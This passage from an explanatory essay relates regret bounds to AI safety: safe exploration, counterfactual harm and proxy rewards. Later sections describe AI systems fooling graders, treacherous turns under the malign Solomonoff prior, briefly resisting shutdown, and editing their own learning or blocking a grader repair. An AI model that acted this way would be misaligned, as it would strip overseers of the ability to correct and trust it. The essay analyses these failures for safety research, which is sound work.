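Bernasconi and colleagues use this to adapt algorithms designed for random data. They divide the game into blocks of doubling length. Before each block, the learner draws samples from the past rounds, trains an algorithm on them with a slightly reduced budget, and then plays each action as often as the algorithm did in training. The training step is necessary because some algorithms with low regret on independent draws fail on shuffled data. For example, an algorithm could keep taking a bad action until the same loss appears twice. It would soon stop on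 independent draws from a finite list, but it would never stop on a shuffled list of distinct losses.

### No violation in any round

A bound on total violation, like a regret bound, doesn't limit what happens in any single round. A designer who can't accept any violation has to forbid it in each round separately.

Sridharan and Yoo study learners that must, with high probability, stay within an unknown limit in every round. The comparator is the best fixed action that also stays within the limit in every round. The learner starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe, which serves some of the same purpose as a mentor. It also gets noisy readings of how close each action comes to the limit.

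Suppose the side effect of a drug is f times the dose and must not exceed 1. The learner knows only that f is between 0 and 1, so doses up to 1 are safe. Measurements of the side effect at that dose might narrow f to between 0.2 and 0.25. Doses up to 4 are then certainly safe, and doses up to 5 may be. An ordinary low-regret algorithm recommends a dose from the larger range, and the learner scales it down until it is certainly safe, so a recommendation of 5 becomes 4. As measurements narrow f further, the two ranges converge and the learner reduces the recommended dose by less.

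For linear losses and limits in d dimensions, this method has regret of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors, where b is the radius of the initial safe set. Halving that radius doubles the bound. The best earlier algorithm Sridharan and Yoo know of for this setting had regret of order T^(2/3).

If the only dose known to be safe is 0, the learner can't make progress. A dose of 0 has no side effect whatever f is, so the readings contain no information and the safe set never grows. Sridharan and Yoo prove a more general result. Suppose that even knowing exactly how close each action in the safe set comes to the limit wouldn't show that any other action is safe. If the best action in the set loses c more per round than the best safe action, the learner's regret over T rounds is at least cT. For example, suppose two drugs have unrelated side effects and only the first is known to be safe.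 A learner that must never cause harm can't try the second, so if the second is safe and better by 0.1 per patient, the learner's regret over a million patients is at least 100,000.

If only total violation matters, the learner can choose directly from the actions that may be safe, and it finds out where the safety limit is partly by crossing it. Sridharan and Yoo show that regret and total violation can both be sublinear in this setting, even when the initial safe set contains only 0.

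### Staying close to a trusted baseline

A designer can require the learner never to fall far behind one trusted baseline policy, such as the standard treatment for a disease, instead of setting a numerical limit. Hedge alone can fall behind any particular expert by order √T. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* presents COMPASS-Hedge, which limits the expected shortfall from the baseline to order (ln T)² in every environment.

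COMPASS-Hedge mixes Hedge with the baseline and gives Hedge more weight only after Hedge has outperformed the baseline. Suppose its current regret budget for Hedge is 100.

1. It follows Hedge with probability 0.01 and the baseline otherwise. While Hedge is within its budget, it trails the baseline by at most 100, so the mixture trails by at most about 1.
2. If the baseline falls more than 200 behind the best expert, Hedge must be at least 100 ahead of the baseline. The mixture has then gained about 1.
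3. The algorithm roughly doubles Hedge's probability to 0.02 and restarts Hedge. The mixture now risks losing about 2 and has to gain about 2 before the next doubling.
4. If Hedge exceeds its budget, the algorithm at least doubles the budget and returns to a low probability.

Gains from earlier phases offset most of the risk in later ones. There are about ln T budgets, and each allows a loss of at most about ln T relative to the baseline.

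*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* also bounds regret against the best expert. The bound is of order √(T ln N) × (ln T)² if the environment reacts only mildly to the learner's past. If losses are independent draws from one distribution and the best expert leads the others by an average of Δ per round, the bound falls to order (ln N)(ln T)²/Δ.

The logarithmic factors are substantial. With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound on the shortfall from the baseline is about 190. The worst-case bound on regret against the best expert is about 500,000, or half a unit per round, and falls to 0.002 per round after a trillion rounds. For independent losses with Δ = 0.1, the bound on regret against the best expert is about 13,000 after a million rounds.

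The baseline guarantee is still a form of standard regret, so it has the usual weaknesses when a single loss can be huge or the environment reacts to the learner.

### A limit on the error rate

A hospital might want to limit mistakes directly. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025), patients arrive one at a time, and the learner either pays for a test that reveals whether a patient is ill or predicts the result from their symptoms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of misclassified patients must be at or below α after every patient. If α is 5%, a single mistake among the first 19 patients would exceed the limit.

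The comparator is a policy built with full knowledge of how symptoms relate to the disease and how common each combination of symptoms is. It gives every patient a score, tests those with scores near zero, and predicts the disease status of the rest. No other policy that keeps the expected error rate at α uses fewer tests. The learner has to estimate the disease model and the distribution of patients, and it widens the range of scores it tests to allow for errors in those estimates. Baharav and colleagues prove that it needs about √T more tests than the comparator, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that patients are independent draws from one smooth distribution and that the disease follows a logistic model.

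An agent can have low regret here and still test most patients. In the version of the model analysed, scores lie between −1 and 1, so even the most confident prediction is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the comparator can predict at most about 19% of patients and has to test the other 81%. Tested patients count as correct classifications, so the overall error rate stays low even though untested patients face a much higher risk. The limit also treats a missed infection and an unnecessary quarantine as equally bad.

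### Counting harm separately

A learner can match or beat a trusted baseline in total while making many individuals worse off. Counterfactual harm measures this in each round as the amount by which the outcome is worse than it would have been under a default action, or zero if it is no worse.

Suppose 50 of every 100 patients recover with the standard treatment and 60 with a new drug. The drug cures 30 patients who would have stayed ill with the standard treatment, but 20 who would have recovered stay ill. The drug's regret against the standard treatment is −10, while its counterfactual harm is 20.

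A designer can add harm to the loss with a weight λ. The standard treatment never causes harm by this definition, so the new drug's combined loss is 20λ − 10 higher per 100 patients. If λ is 1, the new drug's loss is 0.1 higher per patient. Combined losses then range from 0 to 2, which doubles Hedge's regret bound. With two treatments and a million patients drawn at random, the bound is about 1,180. Each use of the new drug adds 0.1 to expected regret, so on average Hedge gives it to at most about 11,800 patients and harms at most about 2,360. Without the harm term, a low-regret learner would give almost everyone the new drug, harming about 200,000 patients and curing about 300,000 others.

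The bound on harm is the regret bound divided by the margin, multiplied by the harm per use, so it grows rapidly as the margin approaches zero. If λ is 0.5, the two treatments have the same combined score. The learner can then give everyone the new drug with no regret, so the regret bound does not limit harm.

The harm term also requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. If 50% of patients recover on the old treatment and 60% on the new drug, the new drug could be harming nobody, or it could be harming 40 patients in every 100 while curing 50 others. If each patient in a trial gets only one treatment, we can't tell these cases apart from the recovery rates alone.

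## Can a learner meet its benchmark and still pursue the wrong goal?

A regret bound sets a minimum for the learner's score but doesn't restrict how the learner earns it. When the score only approximates what people want, a learner can reach that minimum by exploiting the difference, and sometimes that is the only way to reach it.

Suppose a grader scores a model's answers between 0 and 1, and the comparator class has 1,000 policies, 999 of which are honest. The best honest policy's answers score 0.90 and are worth 0.90. The remaining policy writes answers that fool the grader, so they score 0.97 but are worth only 0.20. Each round in which the learner follows an honest policy adds at least 0.07 to its regret, so Hedge's regret bound limits how often the learner can follow one.

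| Rounds | Hedge's regret bound | Most honest rounds, on average | Highest possible true value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 186 | 2,655 (27%) | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 1,858 | 26,550 (2.7%) | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 18,585 | 265,500 (0.3%) | 0.20 |

Without the dishonest policy, the same algorithm would guarantee a true value of at least 0.898 per round over a million rounds, as long as the grader scores honest answers accurately. Adding that one policy to the class raised the guaranteed score but made the answers much worse. An algorithm with lower regret would make them worse still, because lower regret allows fewer honest answers.

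If the dishonest policy scored only 0.901, a learner that stayed honest for a million rounds would have a regret of 1,000, well within the bound of 1,858. Honesty would then be consistent with the bound, but still not needed to meet it.

In a comparator class of 1,000 policies, a designer might find a dishonest policy and remove it. But a class such as "all programs of up to 1,000 bits" includes every dishonest policy that fits within that length, and a designer who could identify them all would already have a grader that those policies can't fool.

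### Which scores are safe to raise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on true reward (1 to 2).

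Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the class of policies. If the robot can act at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is the same for every policy. This holds even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy. For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable proxies exist. But Hedge chooses among policies at random, so its behaviour can fall outside the finite set it competes with.

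This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only two policies, by a tiny amount, and no training process would ever move from one to the other. To find out how much an imperfect reward hurts performance, we have to relate the size of its error to regret.

### When a small error in the reward becomes a large regret

Developers often train language models against a learned reward or an automated judge because human ratings are expensive. They can check the judge's average error on a sample of answers. But training moves the model towards answers that the judge overrates, so a reward that is accurate on average can still lead to large policy regret (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

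Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a simple case. Suppose a base model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times. A good answer is worth 0 and a bad one −1, but the judge scores good answers correctly and gives bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error on the base model's answers is only 0.004. Suppose also that training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × judge's score) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β measures how strongly training optimizes. Hedge does the same if it starts with the base model's probabilities as weights and each answer gets the same score in every round. Its probabilities after t rounds are then those for β = η × t.

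Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret under the true reward ≤ (β/2) × coverage × variance of the judge's error.

The variance is over the answers people have labelled. Coverage is the largest ratio of an answer's frequency after training to its frequency among the labelled answers, across all answers and across training on the judge's reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. Regret here includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the labelled answers come from the base model, the example gives these figures.

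| β | Share of bad answers after training | Coverage | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 13% | 129 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 96% | 957 | 19 | 1.6 |

The judge is the same in every row, so its average error alone doesn't determine the regret. A small average error limits regret only if the labelled answers include enough of the kinds of answers that training will make common.

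Collecting more labels on the base model's answers helps little. Suppose there are 100 equally common bad answers, and a label corrects the judge only on the answer it is for. With β = 10 and 71,000 labels, there is a 95% probability that the trained model still gives bad answers at least 73% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample answers that some plausible reward would make common, and then about 1,500 labels are enough. Their sampling distribution also appears in universal prediction, where it minimizes worst-case regret. They assume that the true reward is close to the judge's, which they admit developers typically can't verify.

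Choosing the best of n answers by a proxy has a similar problem. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen answer scores higher on the proxy than a fresh one in n/(n + 1) of cases, while its true regret can grow like √n. Going from 99 to 9,999 answers raises this win rate from 99% to 99.99% and can raise the regret tenfold. A randomized selection rule keeps the overestimate bounded but lowers the win rate.

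Sometimes there is too little data on one of the options. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with many comparisons between options 1 and 2 but only one between options 2 and 3. That single comparison favours the worse option with a probability of about 0.27. The best-fitting reward can then lead to a choice that is 1 worse than the best option, so the expected shortfall stays above 0.1. A pessimistic method, which marks down options with little data, avoids this.

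A learned reward can also fit its data as well as possible and still lead to terrible behaviour. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), with numbers filled in, an agent starts in state 1, and its attempts to move to state 2 succeed one time in ten. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per round. From there the agent can move to state 3, which gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to state 1. An agent that always tries to move on averages 8.25 per round. But if people's comparisons reflect how promising each state is, the learned reward is 82.5 higher for state 2 than for state 1, because state 2 is next to state 3. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in state 2 forever and gets a true reward of −1 every round.

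Keeping the learner close to familiar behaviour can limit the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes simulated cars that earned a high proxy reward by stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers rarely do. It also proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. This bound weakens as the policy's chi-squared divergence from a base policy increases. In the judge example, this divergence is 0.003 for β = 1 and 914 for β = 10.

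Another option is to replace average error with a stricter measure. *STARC* (2023) defines distances between rewards that are zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. These distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. But calculating the distance requires knowing the true reward.

### Programs that predict well until it matters

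A learner can also go wrong when its score measures exactly the right thing. For example, the bound for Solomonoff's mixture allows it to lose up to L bits more than an L-bit program, and doesn't restrict when those losses occur. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a treacherous turn, in which a system does well in training only until it can stop pretending, as an error "which can be carefully placed to do the most damage".

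In the simplest version of this threat, an honest program is modified by adding an instruction to give a false forecast in round one million. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the modified program has about a billionth of the honest program's weight. Both predict equally well until that round, so the ratio of their weights stays the same and the false forecast has almost no effect on the learner's prediction.

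In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that a treacherous program could be shorter than the honest one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them.
2. The inhabitants work out that their universe has simple laws, so its output has substantial weight in the mixture.
3. They look for other worlds where someone is using the mixture to make an important decision. They then arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions of what that person will observe.
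4. When the decision comes, they output whatever forecast serves their own goals.

The program contains no instruction to deceive anyone, so the deception adds nothing to its length.

Suppose the programs that make a false forecast together have a million times the honest program's weight. The mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million and loses about 20 bits. After that, the false programs have no weight left. If the honest program is a million bits long, the regret bound allows 50,000 such events, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. The bound also covers only bits that the learner eventually sees. If everyone drops a plan because of a false forecast about it, nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

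It is hard to say whether treacherous programs have that much weight. An honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera in it. The simulators can ignore every place where nobody is making an important decision, and Xu guesses that this multiplies their weight by a billion to a trillion, which is worth 30 to 40 bits. But describing the simulators' universe also takes bits. Xu estimates about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for the Game of Life, a simple grid world, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading its output. These figures alone aren't enough to conclude that treacherous programs outweigh honest ones.

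Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, looks for the simulators' remaining advantage. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore gives a robot's sensor no higher probability of being the data source than the inside of a star, whereas simulators would have a reason to choose the sensor. Wyeth reduces the question to whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to describe than our location does, and finds the answer unclear, but guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice.

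Michael Cohen, one of the designers of the pessimistic agent, objects in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* that the inhabitants can't know which events in their universe become output. If 80 output instructions each have three equally likely settings, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 3^80, equivalent to another 127 bits. Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to guess everything, because they can write their message in many places at once. An honest program also needs a complicated rule to read the bits of an arbitrary camera, so he expects that a signal designed to be easy to read would take fewer bits to specify.

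*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) objects that no program can compute the mixture, so the inhabitants can only simulate worlds that use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and simulating a universe is slow, so the inhabitants would have little influence over it. One commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can manipulate its decision without building a copy of the government. The post replied that small differences between the mixture and a substitute might change the conclusion completely, because the problem refers to itself.

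The influence of different simulators might also cancel out. Xu answers that one simple universe could have most of the influence over any given decision, or the simulators could agree to take turns.

A time limit on programs excludes most simulated universes but may not remove the risk. Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a mixture of programs with limited length and running time, which has a similar error bound. One commenter thinks this bound is enough to make the predictor work well. Another suspects the best program might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own. Such a program could stay well within the bound for as long as it liked and choose when to make its errors. A reviewer of Xu's post argues more broadly that any powerful learner, including a neural network, is at risk if it looks for simple explanations of its own observations.

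Asking a mentor may help, at least when the task is to imitate someone. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) describe an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help when unsure. They prove that events unlikely under the demonstrator also have a limited probability under the imitator.

### Too weak to understand, strong enough to do harm

Vanessa Kosoy raised a different problem with a regret bound for an AI that learns what its user wants. The bound measures the AI's choices against the user's own beliefs and preferences, so it guarantees nothing if those beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model accurately.

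The danger may therefore be greatest for AIs of moderate ability. A very weak AI can't do much damage, and a very capable one may be able to model the user. An AI between the two might understand enough to exploit some of the user's beliefs and to cause a catastrophe, but not enough to see why the user would object.

Kosoy therefore proposes a second criterion that must hold even when the AI can't model the user. It compares the AI with a baseline policy that is known to be fairly safe. Pick some future event S, such as the arrival of a better AI, and compare two plans:

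- follow the baseline until S, then switch to the best policy by the user's standards
- let the AI act until S, then switch to the best policy by the user's standards.

The AI's dangerousness is the expected value of following the baseline and then the best policy, minus the expected value of following the AI and then the best policy. For example, suppose that over 100 days the baseline earns 8 per day and the AI earns 10, but the AI uses up a resource that would have been useful later. The best policy can then earn 2,000 after the baseline but only 500 after the AI. The AI is ahead by 1,000 to 800 at day 100, but the baseline is ahead by 2,800 to 1,500 once later earnings are included, so the AI's dangerousness is 1,300.

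If the user's stated beliefs supported a shutdown, an AI that met this criterion could resist it only briefly. Resisting longer would lose the AI too much reward, and doing something irreversible to the user would lose it even more.

It isn't clear that an AI can meet the criterion. Kosoy suggests that the AI could test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions, act only on what these tests support, and otherwise follow the baseline. This doesn't require a hypothesis that fully describes the user. But if the AI relies on debate, the user might change an answer after hearing a rebuttal, and in the worst case the AI can't be certain that no such rebuttal exists.

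### Performance, control and detection

Christiano's proposal for building capable AI from easier subtasks also needs more than a bound on average performance. It alternates between amplification, where many calls to a model solve the parts of a harder task, and distillation, where developers train a new model to do what the amplified system does.

A performance guarantee covers only average performance, so it doesn't rule out a rare attempt to disable human oversight. Christiano therefore adds a control guarantee, which requires that the system never work against its overseers, even on inputs where it performs badly.

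The performance and control guarantees both have to hold after each amplification and each distillation. Wei Dai objected that distillation might break them. Training could introduce some obscure kind of harmful optimization into the new model, and the amplified system would have to notice it. But its performance guarantee allows it to miss rare cases, and its control guarantee covers only its own behaviour. Dai concluded that the argument needs a third guarantee, that the system can detect violations of all three guarantees in its successors. The third is included because a successor that can't detect violations couldn't check the model trained after it.

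Christiano thought the performance guarantee could cover detecting unsafe models if detection was one of the training tasks. About half of the training would go to trying to verify that the current model is safe. A system that kept failing at this would perform poorly on average, which the guarantee rules out if some learnable model can do the task well.

Dai pointed out that even if each model has a 99% chance of being safe, a process with more than 100 steps could still produce an unsafe one. Christiano suggested freezing a model that seems safe and testing it for much longer. Longer testing works if each test has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 10%, 100 tests would all miss the flaw only about once in 38,000 cases. But if the flaw appears only on an input that no tester thinks of, more tests of the same kind don't help. Christiano accepted that his approach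 fails if there is no way to train a model to certify safety.

Another participant questioned whether average performance measures the right thing even when nothing catastrophic happens. A model that types 99.9% of characters correctly does very well on average, but a 1,000-character program it writes has a 37% chance of containing no errors. A single error can make the program crash. Christiano would leave such problems to the overseer, who could penalize a first mistake more heavily than later ones.

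### Editing the learner itself

All these guarantees assume that the learner keeps learning as the proof describes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent that can modify itself may break this assumption. It could make itself less sensitive to feedback, give corrections less weight than other evidence, or remove the hypotheses that a correction would favour. Its training would continue, but corrections would then have little effect.

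An agent running Hedge could keep following a bad expert if it changed its own learning rate or set of experts. Suppose it has two experts with equal weight, and from now on one is always right and the other always wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability that the agent follows the wrong expert falls to 0.7% after 50 rounds. If the agent lowers its learning rate to 0.0001, the same drop takes 50,000 rounds. If it deletes the right expert, it is wrong in every round, yet its regret against the remaining class is zero. The regret theorem is still true, but it no longer bounds the agent's regret against the original class.

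The theory supports only part of this argument. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that the hypotheses an agent can reach by modifying itself are learnable from random data if and only if their VC dimension is bounded. This rules out agents that keep making themselves more complex without limit. But deleting a hypothesis or lowering a learning rate doesn't raise the VC dimension, so the theorem doesn't address the edits in the Hedge example. It also doesn't cover regret on arbitrary sequences, where some classes with finite VC dimension, such as threshold rules, aren't learnable.

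The experimental evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues compare a small classifier that stops training at a set budget with one that continues, and no agent in the experiment modifies itself. The two classifiers have almost the same accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then improves accuracy on new data by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second. Both gains have a reported spread of more than 0.3 points, several times the 0.06-point difference between them. Wang and colleagues present the study as an illustration rather than validation.

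The theory of regret can cover self-modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats the choice of the agent's next policy as part of its current action, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses the same model for less capable agents. In this model, an edit that permanently prevents learning is a trap. As with other traps, policy regret includes the damage, but standard regret can miss it. A learner that doesn't know which edits are traps can't guarantee low policy regret.

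Policy regret can also push the agent towards a bad edit if the score is wrong. For example, the developers of the grader described at the start of this section might repair it after 100,000 rounds, so that the best possible score becomes the honest 0.90. Over a million rounds, an agent that accepts the repair scores at most 907,000 in total, while one that blocks it and keeps fooling the grader scores 970,000. If the comparator class includes a policy that blocks the repair in this way, accepting the repair gives a learner policy regret of at least 63,000, and the learner can keep its policy regret low only by blocking the repair.

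Wang and colleagues propose a check that allows an edit only if it preserves both the agent's usefulness and its ability to learn from corrections. They stress that the agent must not be able to rewrite the check, and suggest outside approval or hardware limits. For Hedge, this would mean keeping the learning rate, the weights and the list of experts on a machine that no expert's action can affect, as the regret theorem assumes.
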